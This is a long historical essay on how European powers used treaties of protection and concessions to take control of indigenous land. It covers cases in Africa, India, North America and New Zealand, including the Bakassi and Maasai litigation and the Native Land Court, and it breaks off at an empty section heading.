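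Lower courts still apply the right of occupancy, sometimes in a tribe's favour. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the Pueblo of Jemez still had aboriginal title to Banco Bonito, part of a national preserve in New Mexico. The government had granted the land to private owners in 1860 and bought it back in 2000, but neither transaction ended the Pueblo's right of occupancy. Under *Tee-Hit-Ton*, Congress could still extinguish that title without paying for it.

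## How did treaties of protection turn into control of the land?

On paper, an African ruler who signed a treaty of protection gave up much less than an American tribe that sold its land, because he kept control of everything except his foreign relations. Lord Selborne, Britain's Lord Chancellor, wrote in January 1885 that a protectorate recognised the inhabitants' right to their own country, and that the protecting power took only the territorial rights it needed to maintain its authority and do its duty. The year before, the consul Edward Hewett had assured Jaja, the ruler of Opobo in the Niger Delta, "The Queen does not want to take your country or your markets," but said she was anxious that no other nation should take them. According to van der Linden, by 1891 a British consul-general was governing the Delta much as if it were a colony.

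### From diplomacy to waste land

A British protectorate usually began with a promise about diplomacy. The king and chiefs of Opobo, for example, agreed not to correspond or make treaties with any foreign power without Britain's approval. They could then no longer ask France or Germany for better terms, just as an American tribe under pre-emption could not seek another buyer for its land.

The protecting power then sent an adviser, and a ruler who had promised to follow an official's advice was hard to tell from a subordinate. In 1887 the chiefs of Obako, on the upper Opobo River, promised to act on British officers' advice about justice, trade and the development of the country. Three years later a British company signed a treaty with Umtasa, the ruler of Manica, on what is now the border between Zimbabwe and Mozambique. The treaty, *Mufambo Basukos Concession 1890*, gave him £100 a year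 and a British Resident with a police escort to keep order.

The next step was jurisdiction, which began with consuls trying Europeans who did not want to be tried by African courts. Under the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1890 the Crown could use any jurisdiction it had obtained in a foreign country as fully as if it had conquered the place. Unlike French and German lawyers, British lawyers at first held that a protectorate gave Britain no authority over Frenchmen or Germans living there. But in May 1891 an Order in Council empowered the high commissioner for South Africa to provide for the government of "all persons" in a region that included Mashonaland, although Britain still recognised an African king as sovereign there.

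Britain claimed control of land last, because its ministers had said that protection did not affect land rights. In 1895 the colonial secretary, Lord Ripon, wrote that Britain did not claim the land rights in Bechuanaland because it was a protectorate. The Privy Council discussed his despatch in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919). But in December 1899 the government's law officers advised on East Africa that where a protectorate had no settled form of government, the Crown acquired the right to deal with waste and unoccupied land with the protectorate itself. Officials there were soon selling and leasing land to white settlers, and in 1915 an ordinance extended the definition of "Crown land" to include land that Africans were occupying.

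Much African land could look like waste to an official who counted only the fields under crops. Farmers in many regions cultivated a field for a few seasons and then left it fallow for years, and herders moved with the rains, so most of the country had no crops on it at any given time.

### A claim that cost a letter

The European powers made this sequence more attractive at the Berlin Conference, which met from November 1884 to February 1885 to settle rules for trade and new claims in Africa. Under Article 34 of the Berlin Act, which The World and Japan Database reprints, a state that took possession of new land on the African coast or assumed a protectorate there had to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Under Article 35, the signatories also had to establish enough authority to protect existing rights and freedom of trade, but only "in the regions occupied by them".

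Only the first article covers protectorates. An earlier draft of the second had included them, but Britain objected and the conference gave way. A government that annexed a stretch of coast therefore had to pay for officials, courts and police, while one that declared a protectorate could meet its obligations with a signed treaty and a letter. Van der Linden describes the protectorate as a device that politicians adopted mainly to save money. Neither article applied to the interior, which was most of the continent, so claims there did not require even the letter.

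A claim that rested only on a treaty was weak if a rival chose to ignore it. George Goldie's Royal Niger Company had relied since 1885 on treaties with the rulers of Bussa, on the middle Niger, but had stationed nobody there. French troops occupied the town in 1897. Britain raised a new force, the West African Frontier Force, and set up a post beside every French one until the two governments agreed on a boundary in June 1898. Van der Linden gives this competition as one of two reasons why Britain began to rule its protectorates directly. The other was the growing number of disputes among traders, settlers and Africans, which the treaties had given nobody the power to settle.

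### Filling in the blanks

Goldie's company had been collecting treaties for years and had 37 by 1884. In 1886 the Crown gave it a charter to govern the territories they covered. British agents, including the company's, eventually signed hundreds of treaties in what became Nigeria. They could work quickly because the text was already written. The Foreign Office sent Hewett out with forms containing the same eight articles, and its librarian, Edward Hertslet, later sorted the company's treaties of 1884 to 1892 into ten standard types. The agent filled in the date, place, names, territory and value of the goods he was handing over.

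The small changes between forms mattered a great deal. In one early version, the company promised not to encroach on private property unless it had agreed a price with the owner. In a later one, the ruler ceded "the whole of our territory" for ever, along with full jurisdiction and the sole right to mine. The company would leave native laws alone only so far as it judged them consistent with good government and the progress of civilisation. It would pay private landowners "a reasonable amount" for any land it needed, but Van der Linden finds that it hardly ever paid compensation. Even an honest agent might have had trouble identifying a "private landowner" where families held land in common.

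Officials adapted the treaty forms only slightly to local conditions. According to Urhobo Digital Library Museum's *Colonial History*, Britain reused the text of an 1884 treaty with the Itsekiri across much of Nigeria, removing the article on privileges for British ships in upland countries. Umtasa's kingdom was inland, but his agreement still gave the company the right to build docks and harbours, run tramways and carry on "the business of banking in all branches".

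How well rulers understood the treaties they signed is disputed. Frederick Lugard, who negotiated treaties in Africa for British companies, claimed that rulers discussed every clause, sometimes for days, and foresaw its consequences almost as well as Europeans would. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some rulers certainly judged the offers shrewdly and sought a treaty with one European power as protection against another or against an African neighbour.

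### Lobengula's concession

Lobengula ruled the Ndebele, whom the British called the Matabele, in what is now Zimbabwe, and claimed authority over the Shona to the east. In February 1888 he promised not to cede territory or negotiate with foreign powers without British approval. On 30 October he signed a concession to Charles Rudd and two partners, who were working for the diamond magnate Cecil Rhodes.

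The *Rudd Concession*, as published by South African History Online, covers only minerals. The three men would pay King Lobengula £100 every lunar month and deliver 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and either an armed steamboat for the Zambezi or, if he preferred, £500. In return they received exclusive charge of all metals and minerals in his dominions, and "full power to do all things that they may deem necessary" to extract them. They could also keep out anyone else seeking land or mining rights, and Lobengula could grant neither without their consent.

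Charles Helm, the missionary who interpreted, certified that he had explained the document fully. He later reported that Rudd's party had also promised to bring no more than ten white men to dig and to obey the country's laws, but neither promise is in the text. Hansard's *South Africa the De Beers Mine* records a minister telling the House of Commons that both of the British officials concerned had been away from the king's town on the day the king signed.

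Lobengula soon heard what he was supposed to have granted. In a notice of 18 January 1889, which Hansard reprints from a newspaper, he suspended the concession while he investigated. In April he wrote to Queen Victoria that he would not recognise the paper, because it contained neither his words nor the words of the men who had obtained it. Her government had meanwhile advised him that a king gives a stranger an ox, not his whole herd. Seven months after this advice, it granted a royal charter to Rhodes's British South Africa Company, whose main asset was the concession.

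The Colonial Office warned the company that the concession gave it no power to govern. It also said the company should find out whether Lobengula would accept an armed police force before sending one into Matabeleland. In 1890, with the high commissioner's consent, the company instead sent an armed column of settlers into Mashonaland. The company had promised the settlers land that it did not have.

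In November 1891 Lobengula gave Edward Lippert, a German financier, the exclusive right to lay out, grant or lease farms and townships for a hundred years. Lobengula seems to have thought he was setting Lippert against Rhodes, but Lippert had already agreed to sell the concession to Rhodes's company. Zimfieldguide's *Land and the British South Africa Company* explains that Rhodes valued the purchase as a title to land, which the Rudd Concession had not given him.

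In July 1893 an Ndebele force attacked Shona people around the company's settlement at Victoria. Lord Sumner, delivering the Privy Council's report, said the attack threatened the settlers and led to war. He did not mention that in August, before the invasion began, the company had promised each volunteer a farm of about 6,000 acres, gold claims and a share of any captured cattle. The company's men fought three battles against forces of 5,000 or more and took Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo. On 19 December Rhodes told the volunteers there that they would be the first to choose land. The king was then a fugitive and probably died the following month.

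### Who owned the rest?

Twenty years later the company had granted farms to many settlers, but a vast area remained ungranted, including the reserves where it had put Africans. The settlers' elected representatives disputed the company's claim to own this "unalienated" land, and in 1914 the government referred the question to the Privy Council. According to a paper from the Public Record Office, the Crown's law officers thought the question extremely difficult, partly because of the "obscure and uncertain character of native rights".

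The company relied on the Lippert Concession, but Sumner concluded that it was "valueless" as a title deed. He read it as an English court would read any private contract, and found no words that conveyed land. Lippert could only allot land to others in Lobengula's name, so he had at most a personal claim against the king and his heirs, and none against a Crown that had replaced them "by right of the sword". The company had also never granted land in Lobengula's name or paid him the annual sum due.

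British sympathisers paid for lawyers to represent the Africans. The lawyers argued that the Africans had owned the land from time immemorial and had never agreed to give it up. Sumner called their evidence slender. He acknowledged that the First World War had prevented them from collecting more, but he refused to postpone the case. He ranked peoples by how closely their ideas of property resembled English ones, and placed the peoples of Southern Rhodesia towards the bottom.

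He then reasoned that their rights made no difference. If the rights were not private property, the Crown had acquired them by conquest. If they were, the law presumed that a conqueror respected them unless it showed a contrary intention, and the Crown had shown one in its Orders in Council of 1894 and 1898, which set up reserves and opened the rest of the country to white settlement. When Marshall applied the same presumption to Juan Percheman's Florida grant, it protected the owner. In exchange for their rights, the company had to assign the Africans "sufficient" land, and the Colonial Office (1914) and the company were still arguing over this when the case began.

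The Crown had never annexed the country or formally claimed to own its soil. Sumner held that neither step was necessary, because the Crown had made itself the owner by disposing of the land. The Crown could establish its title from its own conduct, but the Africans had to prove exactly what their rights had been before 1893.

Sumner also objected that if Lippert's paper had been a title deed, the whole tribe would have lived on "sufferance" in its own country, dependent on a stranger for gardens and pasture. This is a good argument against the company, but his own ruling put the Africans in much the same position, dependent on the Crown. A minister later told the Commons that Africans had always been allowed to live on unalienated land outside the reserves if they paid a small rent (Hansard, *Southern Rhodesia Native Settlers*).

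The company lost the land, but the court held that it could recover what it had properly spent on governing the country, and in 1923 Britain paid it £3.75 million. The company also kept the minerals, under a concession that Lobengula had repudiated. The Spectator (1918) called the judgment "a model of good law and good sense". Critical Legal Thinking's *Whoever owns the land, the natives do not* (2018) describes the judgment as upholding the wholesale expropriation of a country.

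Lobengula's signatures did not transfer the land to anyone. The Rudd Concession helped Rhodes obtain a charter, which enabled him to bring in settlers, and the Crown gained its title through the war they fought. Sumner thought that the Lippert Concession, though it conveyed nothing, might help explain why the Crown had put the company in charge.

### Why Indian princes kept their thrones

Indian rulers had made similar promises to the East India Company from the late eighteenth century. Under what the British called subsidiary alliances, a ruler gave up his foreign relations, accepted a British Resident and paid for British troops. If he could not pay, he might have to cede territory instead, as the ruler of Awadh did in 1801. The British called their supremacy over these states "paramountcy" and avoided defining it.

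Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, used paramountcy to remove rulers. Under his doctrine of lapse, a dependent state passed to the Company if its ruler died without a natural heir, unless the Company had approved an adoption. Hindu law treated an adopted son as a full heir, but Dalhousie accepted this only for a ruler's private property. When he annexed Jhansi in 1854, the late raja's adopted son could therefore inherit the family's goods but not the throne. The Company took Satara and Nagpur under the same doctrine. It annexed Awadh in 1856 on the ground of misgovernment instead.

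In 1857 much of northern India rebelled. Jhansi and Awadh became centres of the revolt, while most of the remaining princes stayed loyal or neutral. The British Crown took over from the East India Company in 1858, declared that it wanted no more territory and promised to respect the princes' rights. It soon gave many of them written permission to adopt heirs. When it deposed the ruler of Baroda in 1875, it put an adopted boy from his family on the throne instead of annexing the state.

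In 1947 more than 560 princely states still covered about two fifths of the subcontinent. Britain ended its paramountcy over them that August, and nearly all of them joined India or Pakistan. At first they usually handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. India then absorbed the states that had joined it, and sent in the army to take Hyderabad. It let the rulers keep their titles and the private property agreed with them, and gave them a tax-free allowance, but it abolished the titles and allowances in 1971.

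One possible explanation is that the British saw Indian states as more like their own. In 1757 the government's law officers, Charles Pratt and Charles Yorke, advised that when an Indian prince granted land to the East India Company, the property passed to the Company without a Crown grant. (American speculators circulated a version of the opinion that left out India, and William Murray showed a copy to a British commander before buying land in Illinois.) In Lobengula's country, by contrast, an 1891 proclamation barred courts from recognising any chief's concession until a British minister had approved it. But Dalhousie annexed Satara and Nagpur even though they had written laws, treasuries and tax officials.

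The rebellion explains more, because it showed that annexation could cost far more than it brought in, and the British never used the doctrine of lapse again. They also had less reason to want the land, since few Britons came to India to farm and the government could profit from a prince's country through tribute and trade while he paid to run it. His subjects did not necessarily benefit, because he could tax them heavily with the backing of British troops.

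The same seems to have been true outside India, in Bechuanaland, now Botswana. Much of it was too dry to attract white farmers. In 1895 three of its chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, travelled to London to keep Rhodes's company out. They gave up a strip of land for his railway to Bulawayo but kept most of their country under British protection.

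## Did treaties with indigenous rulers bind the states that signed them?

European agents drew up their agreements with African rulers to look like treaties between European states, with numbered articles, signatures and witnesses, but leading British jurists denied that they were treaties. William Edward Hall, whose *Treatise on International Law* first appeared in 1880, regarded international law as a product of modern European civilisation. He held that a country outside that civilisation came under this law only if it formally joined the states already governed by it. Westlake also divided the world into states that belonged to international society and peoples that did not, and left the treatment of those peoples to the conscience of whichever state acquired sovereignty over them.

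On this theory, a chief's signature served only as evidence against rival powers. If Britain broke its promises, the chief had no legal complaint. In a passage that van der Linden quotes, Schmitt later denied that a European state succeeded to anything the chiefs had held, even if it had signed treaties with them and considered those treaties binding.

Under the theory, a chief was competent to sign away his country but not to hold the other side to its promises in return. English law, by contrast, protected people it considered incapable. An adult who made a contract with a child was generally bound by it, while the child could usually get out of it. Jurists often compared indigenous peoples to children or wards but did not extend this protection to them.

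A positivist could reply that the chief had transferred nothing, and that the European state had gained title by occupying the country itself. This argument is consistent, but governments seldom made it, preferring to cite the chiefs' signatures on the treaties.

A ruler with a strong enough army could enforce his own reading of a treaty. In 1889 Menelik II of Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Italy. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy's diplomats to deal with other powers, but the Italian text obliged him to. Italy notified the other powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik renounced the treaty and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

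### An annuity and an island

The question reached international tribunals in the 1920s. One case concerned the Cayuga, one of the six nations of the Iroquois confederacy. The Cayuga had sided with Britain in the American Revolution, and American troops devastated their land in central New York. By 1790 most of them had probably moved to Canada. They ceded their land to New York by treaty, and in 1795 New York promised to pay "the Cayuga Nation" $1,800 a year forever. Cayuga on both sides of the border shared the money until 1810. The two groups fought on opposite sides in the War of 1812, and from then on New York paid only those in the United States. Britain eventually took up the Canadian Cayuga's claim before an arbitral tribunal.

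In its 1926 award, the tribunal held that an Indian tribe "is not a legal unit of international law". A tribe existed in law only so far as the state governing its land recognised it, and that state was the sole judge of its relations with the tribe. New York, which had promised the money, could therefore decide who counted as the nation it owed.

The Canadian Cayuga still won $100,000. In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, the United States had promised Britain to restore the rights that its Indian enemies had enjoyed in 1811. The arbitrators also had to apply equity as well as international law, and they thought it unjust to put the form of the 1795 treaty above its substance, since New York had in effect imposed its wording on the Cayuga. The award thus depended on a promise between two recognised states, the arbitrators' sense of fairness, and Britain's willingness to bring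 the case.

In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief from the Grand River reserve in Canada, tried to bring a claim without a state to sponsor it. He went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to help the Six Nations bring Canada before the Permanent Court of International Justice over promises that Britain had made since 1784. A few small states supported him, but Britain, which was pressing the Cayuga's claim against the United States in the same years, kept his petition off the agenda. In 1924 Canada replaced the hereditary council that had sent him.

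In the *Island of Palmas Case (U.S. v. Netherlands)* (1928), the Swiss arbitrator Max Huber considered contracts that the Dutch had made since 1677 with princes in the nearby Sangi islands. The earliest required the prince to keep out Spaniards and to tolerate no religion except Dutch Reformed Protestantism. Huber held that agreements with rulers outside the community of nations were not treaties that could create international rights and obligations, but that they were facts which international law "must in certain circumstances take account" of. He described such an arrangement as "a form of internal organisation of a colonial territory" rather than an agreement between equals.

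Huber's ruling applied the positivists' theory. The Netherlands could therefore cite the contracts against the United States as evidence that it governed Palmas, but the princes who had signed them could not have cited them against the Netherlands.

### Western Sahara and Bakassi

In December 1884 Spain announced that it was placing part of the Saharan coast under its protection, and cited documents that the "independent tribes" there had signed with a Spanish colonial society. Ninety years later, when Spain was preparing to leave, Morocco and Mauritania claimed the territory. The UN General Assembly asked whether the territory had been terra nullius when Spain colonised it.

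In its 1975 advisory opinion *Western Sahara*, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that the territory had not been terra nullius when Spain colonised it. The inhabitants were nomads, but they had a social and political organisation and chiefs "competent to represent them". The judges found that European states had generally acquired such territories by agreement with local rulers, not by occupying them as ownerless land. They called these agreements "derivative roots of title", meaning that the European state got its title from someone who already held it. This seriously weakened the positivist theory. But the judges declined to say whether Spain's agreements were lawful, because the UN General Assembly had not asked. The Sahrawis, whose ancestors had made the agreements, had no right to address the Court.

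The Court returned to the question after Cameroon sued Nigeria in 1994 over Bakassi, a swampy peninsula on the Gulf of Guinea with rich fisheries and the prospect of oil. On 10 September 1884 the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar, a group of Efik trading towns, had signed a treaty with Consul Hewett. Queen Victoria extended them her "gracious favour and protection", and they promised not to deal with any foreign power without Britain's approval. In March 1913 Britain and Germany agreed on a boundary that put Bakassi in German Cameroon.

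Nigeria, a former colony like Cameroon, argued that Britain had promised only to protect Old Calabar and could not give away what it did not have. Cameroon replied that Old Calabar was a "colonial protectorate", in which the protecting state acquired the power to cede territory without consulting the inhabitants.

In *Land and Maritime Boundary* (2002), the International Court of Justice accepted that some treaties of protection had left a ruler's sovereignty intact, as in Morocco, Tunisia, Bahrain and Qatar. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, it said that European powers had made them "not with States, but rather with important indigenous rulers exercising local rule". The Court found no convincing evidence of a central authority in Old Calabar, only townships whose chiefs owed a general allegiance to more important ones. A British consul had reported in 1888 that consular officers administered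 the whole coast. British lists of protected states never mentioned Old Calabar, and Nigeria could not show that Old Calabar's rulers had played any relevant role after 1884 or had protested in 1913. The Court concluded that the law of the time had allowed Britain to fix the boundary with Germany, and it awarded Bakassi to Cameroon by thirteen votes to three.

Much of this evidence is equally consistent with a breach of the treaty. If Britain had promised to protect Old Calabar and then governed it, consuls would have reported that they were administering the country, and officials would have left it off their lists of protected states. The rulers' absence from diplomacy is weak evidence too, since the treaty forbade them to write to foreign governments without permission. In 1913, the year of the boundary agreement, they sent a delegation to London to discuss land tenure, but the Court treated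 the visit as confirmation that Britain ruled them indirectly.

### The judges who disagreed

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (2002) argues that the majority recognised "political reality" when it should have applied the treaty. In Koroma's view, the judgment violated the treaty's express terms and the principle that parties must keep their agreements, and was "not only illegal but unjust". Bola Ajibola, the judge Nigeria appointed for the case, also dissented.

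*Declaration of Judge Rezek* argues that only the treaty of 1884 could have justified Britain's position as protector, so if the chiefs had no power to make an international agreement, it was hard to see what right Britain had to be there. Rezek also thought it paradoxical that Cameroon had been driven to repeat some of the least acceptable maxims of colonialism.

Even some judges in the majority were uneasy. Judge Ranjeva agreed with the result and the reasoning, but found it "surprising" that a literal application of the law of the time seemed to produce the maxim that agreements with indigenous rulers need not be kept (*Separate Opinion of Judge Ranjeva*, 2002). Judge Al-Khasawneh would have relied on Nigeria's conduct, which he thought left no doubt that it had recognised Cameroon's sovereignty (*Separate Opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh*, 2002). He called the majority's reliance on other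 sources of title unnecessary and "unfortunate", and saw a moral difficulty in reconciling protecting a country with dismembering it.

The Court cited its 1975 opinion in support of its 2002 judgment, and the wording of the two is compatible. In 1975 the Court said that agreements with local rulers could be roots of title whether or not they amounted to cessions, but it left open what any particular agreement transferred. In 2002 it decided that a treaty of protection could transfer enough authority for Britain to settle a boundary to the chiefs' detriment.

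The reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Someone who derives title from another person gets only what that person agreed to give, and the chiefs of Old Calabar had given up control of their foreign relations, not their land. If the chiefs were sovereign in 1884, Britain received only as much of their sovereignty as the treaty gave it. If they were not sovereign, because Old Calabar was not a state, Britain cannot have derived sovereignty from them. Al-Khasawneh therefore seems right that the 1975 opinion gave "no real support" on this question.

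The Nigerian government at first rejected the judgment. In a statement that Citizenship Rights in Africa republishes, it complained that the Court had disregarded the "inalienable rights" of the people of Old Calabar to their land. But Nigeria agreed in 2006 to withdraw and completed the handover in 2008.

### The Maasai go to court

A people with no access to an international court could try the courts of the protecting power. The Maasai did so in the East Africa Protectorate, now Kenya. In 1904 their leaders agreed to leave Rift Valley grazing land that white settlers wanted and move to two reserves. The agreement was to last "so long as the Masai as a race shall exist". In 1911 the government obtained a second agreement, under which the Maasai gave up the northern reserve, Laikipia. The government began moving some 10,000 people and their herds south.

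A group of northern Maasai sued, arguing that the men who signed in 1911 had no authority to bind them and that the 1904 agreement was therefore still in force. They also claimed damages for lost livestock. The High Court dismissed their case in May 1913, and the Court of Appeal for Eastern Africa upheld the decision that December.

The judges held that the protectorate was legally a foreign country, and that the Maasai were protected foreigners rather than British subjects. The Maasai had kept enough sovereignty to make treaties with the Crown, so the agreements of 1904 and 1911 were treaties. Moving the Maasai under them was therefore an act of state, which a domestic court could not review. The judges also could not decide whether the right people had signed.

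The act of state rule makes sense between governments that can deal with each other. If Britain broke a treaty with France and a French merchant suffered, an English judge could reasonably leave France to complain. But the Maasai had agreed to let the government they were suing handle their external relations, so nobody else could complain for them.

Together, the two rules left the Maasai with no forum that would enforce their agreement. The agreement was not a treaty under the rule in the Cayuga and Palmas cases, because the Maasai were not a state. The protectorate's own courts held that the Maasai had been sovereign enough to make a treaty, and refused to enforce the agreement because it was one. Britain took both positions in 1913. In March it gave Bakassi to Germany without the consent of Old Calabar's rulers, and two months later it defeated the Maasai in court on the ground that they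 could make treaties.

Some domestic courts did enforce treaties with indigenous peoples, as the US Supreme Court did against Georgia in *Worcester*, but national legislatures could override those treaties. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the same court let Congress break an 1867 treaty under which the Kiowa and Comanche could lose no more land unless three quarters of their adult men agreed. Judges in the British Empire likewise held that they could enforce the Treaty of Waitangi only as far as a statute had adopted it.

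At the 1962 London conference on Kenya's independence, Maasai delegates asked Britain to return the land they had lost under the agreements, but Britain refused.

### Were the treaties binding all along?

The lawyer C. H. Alexandrowicz argued that the positivists had misdescribed the law of their own day. He showed in the 1960s that European powers had dealt with Asian rulers as sovereigns for centuries, under a law of nations that was not limited to European states. In *The European-African Confrontation* (1973) he extended the argument to Africa. European governments had sent authorised agents, ratified what they signed, and presented the treaties to one another as valid transfers of title. Those transfers could be valid only if African rulers had the legal capacity to make them. If they did, Alexandrowicz reasoned, the treaties bound both sides, and a European power that turned a protectorate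 into a colony without a new agreement broke its word.

Van der Linden examined treaties in British Nigeria, French Equatorial Africa and German Cameroon. She concludes that they were binding under the international law of the time, and that the colonial powers systematically breached them by taking over internal government and interfering with land ownership.

Germany clearly breached the treaty that gave it sovereignty over the Duala in Cameroon. In July 1884 the Duala kings ceded sovereignty over their country to two Hamburg trading firms, which passed it to the German Empire, but the kings reserved the ground their towns stood on and the land they farmed. From 1910 the colonial government planned to expropriate the Duala along the river and create a separate European quarter. Rudolf Manga Bell, a grandson of one of the signatory kings, had gone to school in Germany and knew the treaty's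 terms. He cited it in petitions to the Reichstag and secretly sent an envoy to Berlin to hire a lawyer. The Reichstag eventually let the expropriation go ahead. On 8 August 1914 the colonial government hanged Manga Bell and his envoy for treason.

The usual reply is the intertemporal rule, which requires lawyers to judge an act by the law of its own time. Both sides accepted it in the Palmas case, where Huber wrote that a legal fact "must be appreciated in the light of the law contemporary with it". The rule protects people from standards they could not have known. It also prevents a government today from having an old treaty declared void merely because modern law condemns colonialism.

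But the rule does not refute Alexandrowicz or van der Linden, because they make claims about the law of the time, which they infer from what governments did. In 2002 the Court supported its view of "the law at the time" mainly with Huber's award of 1928 and its own opinion of 1975, and it did not examine what British ministers such as Selborne had said about protectorates in the 1880s.

Huber's rule also distinguished between creating a right and keeping it, and held that a right must continue to meet the law's conditions as they develop. Even if merely sighting Palmas had given Spain sovereignty in the sixteenth century, that title could not survive once the law required a state to govern what it claimed. By the same reasoning, a colonial title acquired by treaty might fail once international law had rejected colonial rule. In 2002 the Court did not apply this part of the rule. It held that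 the treaties' consequences must "be given effect today", even if the way Britain had acquired territory was no longer lawful. The Court had a practical reason for caution, because African governments had agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they inherited, and reopening one colonial boundary could have unsettled many others.

A better reply to the revisionists is that governments used these treaties without believing they were bound by them. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it from a sense of legal obligation, and collecting signatures to keep rivals out does not show that sense. Yet the same governments gave specific undertakings about land and internal rule, and ministers repeated them in official letters when they could have said that the treaties had no legal force. On the whole, van der Linden's argument is more convincing than this reply for the 1880s. It is weaker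 for 1913, by which time European powers had long treated African protectorates much like colonies, although the African rulers had never agreed to the change.

Treating the treaties as binding would not always help the people whose rulers signed them. If African rulers had full capacity to make treaties, the total cessions on Goldie's printed forms would also be valid, unless someone could prove fraud, force or false translation after more than a century. The argument most helps people like the Duala and the Efik, whose written treaties reserved some rights to them.

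Finding a claimant is also difficult. Van der Linden herself doubts that the former colonial powers can now be held legally responsible, partly because many of the original parties no longer exist in a form that could sue. She looks to official recognition of the wrong instead. When the International Court of Justice asked when the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar had ceased to exist as a separate entity, Nigeria replied that there was no clear-cut answer. Calabar still has an Obong, or paramount ruler, but only states can bring a case before the Court.

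## How did New Zealand's Native Land Court turn customary land into land that could be sold?

The chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840 received a firmer promise about land than the rulers of Old Calabar did. In the English text, the Queen guaranteed Māori "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. In that text, the chiefs also ceded sovereignty and gave the Crown pre-emption over any land they chose to sell.

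More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, nearly all on a Māori text that differs from the English one. In it they gave the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or government, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands. Ward (1997) notes in *National Overview* that modern scholars read *tino rangatiratanga* as closer to self-determination than to possession. The Māori text also mentions selling land to the Queen but does not make clear that nobody else could buy it.

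Māori held land under customary tenure, in which several groups could have rights in the same place. One family might grow sweet potatoes on a piece of ground where another snared birds and a third had an eel weir. They held these rights as members of a hapū, a kin group whose leaders decided whether to admit outsiders, and no individual could sell the land.

### Ending the Crown's monopoly

Early governors bought land cheaply because pre-emption kept out other bidders, and they resold it to settlers to help pay for the colony. Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown contracted with the Ngāi Tahu people for about 34.5 million acres of the South Island, more than half of New Zealand, and left them too little land to live on.

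Most Māori lived in the North Island, where they increasingly refused to sell land during the 1850s. From 1857 several tribes joined to set up a Māori king, partly to keep their land. In 1860 the government tried to buy a block at Waitara, in Taranaki, without the consent of all its owners, and sent soldiers to enforce the purchase.

Many settlers blamed pre-emption for the shortage of land. They could not legally buy or lease land from Māori, and they expected individuals to sell more readily than chiefs did. Some Māori disliked the rule too, because they could sell only at the government's price.

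The preamble to the New Zealand Parliament's *Native Lands Act 1862* repeated the Treaty's guarantee of land, then provided for the Queen to waive pre-emption, her exclusive right to buy Māori land, "in favor of the Natives". A court under a European magistrate would decide who owned a block by Māori custom and issue a certificate. The individuals named in it could then sell to anyone. The stated aim was to have Māori ownership "assimilated as nearly as possible to the ownership of land according to British law". In 1870 the minister of justice, Henry Sewell, told the Legislative Council more bluntly that the land laws were meant to open the North Island to colonisation and to bring about "the detribalization of the Natives".

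### A hearing that owners could not safely miss

The 1862 Act hardly operated. The New Zealand Parliament's *Native Lands Act, 1865* replaced it and established the Native Land Court as a permanent court for the whole colony.

Any Māori could start a case. According to an official summary from 1891, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, the claimant only had to name the land, name the people he admitted had an interest in it and ask for an investigation. He did not need his hapū's agreement. The court then announced a sitting, often in a settler town some distance away, and decided ownership on the evidence people brought to it.

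Owners who stayed away, because they rejected the court or never saw the notice, could lose their land to relatives or rivals who attended. Once the governor issued a Crown grant, it barred the rights of everyone not named in it. Those who lost could only ask the governor to order a rehearing. A hapū that wanted to keep its land under custom had to defend it in court, and if it won, it received a title that its members could sell.

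Going to court was expensive. The judges would not issue a certificate until a licensed surveyor had marked out the land. Under the 1865 Act, judges could postpone fees and secure them on the land, divide survey costs among the parties, and order the Crown grant to be delivered to the surveyor. The *Native Land Court Rules*, published in the New Zealand Gazette in 1867, required judges to set fees for both the claimant and the counter-claimant and record whether each had paid or been charged. Families also had to buy food and lodging for sittings that could last weeks, often on credit from storekeepers interested in land.

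### The ten owners

Under the 1865 Act the court could put no more than ten people on a certificate. It could name a tribe as owner if the block was larger than 5,000 acres, but judges almost never did. Parliament may have meant the ten to act as trustees for everyone else, but the certificates did not make them so. Te Ara's *The Native Land Court in practice* explains that they became the legal owners once they had Crown grants. Each could sell or mortgage his share without asking the rest of the hapū.

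The results were worst in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island. Storekeepers there gave chiefs credit for fencing wire, building materials, brandy and suits, and then pressed them for payment. A government official, G. S. Cooper, reported in 1867 that some chiefs had borrowed "to an extent almost incredible" and were selling land "in every direction" to pay. A commission chaired by Justice C. W. Richmond investigated in 1873. It rejected the charges of fraud against settlers but strongly criticised the court.

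Parliament had already tried to fix the ten-owner rule. Under an 1867 Act, the court had to find out who all the owners were, and nobody could sell the land until the court had subdivided it. But the body of the certificate of title still named ten owners, who could lease the land and keep the rent, according to a complaint on a later page of the 1891 summary at the National Library of New Zealand.

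### Everyone becomes an owner

In 1873 the native minister, Donald McLean, persuaded Parliament to try the opposite approach. That year's Native Land Act required the court to list every owner of a block, including children, in a "memorial of ownership". The owners could lease the land for up to 21 years but sell it only if they all agreed. A judge had to check that each sale was fair and explain its effect to the sellers. District officers were to set aside at least fifty acres of reserves for every Māori man, woman and child.

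The Act also contained a way around the need for unanimity. If some owners wanted to sell and others refused, and a majority wanted the land divided, the court could separate the sellers' portion from the rest. A buyer's agent could therefore visit the owners one by one, pay each for a signature and apply for a partition when he had enough, rather than having to persuade a hapū at a meeting. From 1877 the Crown could have the shares it had bought separated from a block in much the same way.

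Officials ignored most of the safeguards. A royal commission reported in 1891 that the government had appointed no district officers and set aside no reserves under the Act. According to its report, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, a buyer could get a foothold in any block for "some paltry bribe". The commissioners wrote contemptuously about Māori, calling most of the owners "ignorant barbarians", but they blamed Parliament for the system.

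They also found that the people who kept their land could hardly use it. The court had given each owner an undivided share in the whole block rather than a particular field, and Parliament had let owners sell their shares individually. If one man sowed a crop, a hundred others could claim it, and if he fenced a paddock, they could put their cattle in it. Chiefs had once settled such disputes, but the new titles gave them no more authority than any other listed owner.

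### A block of four thousand acres

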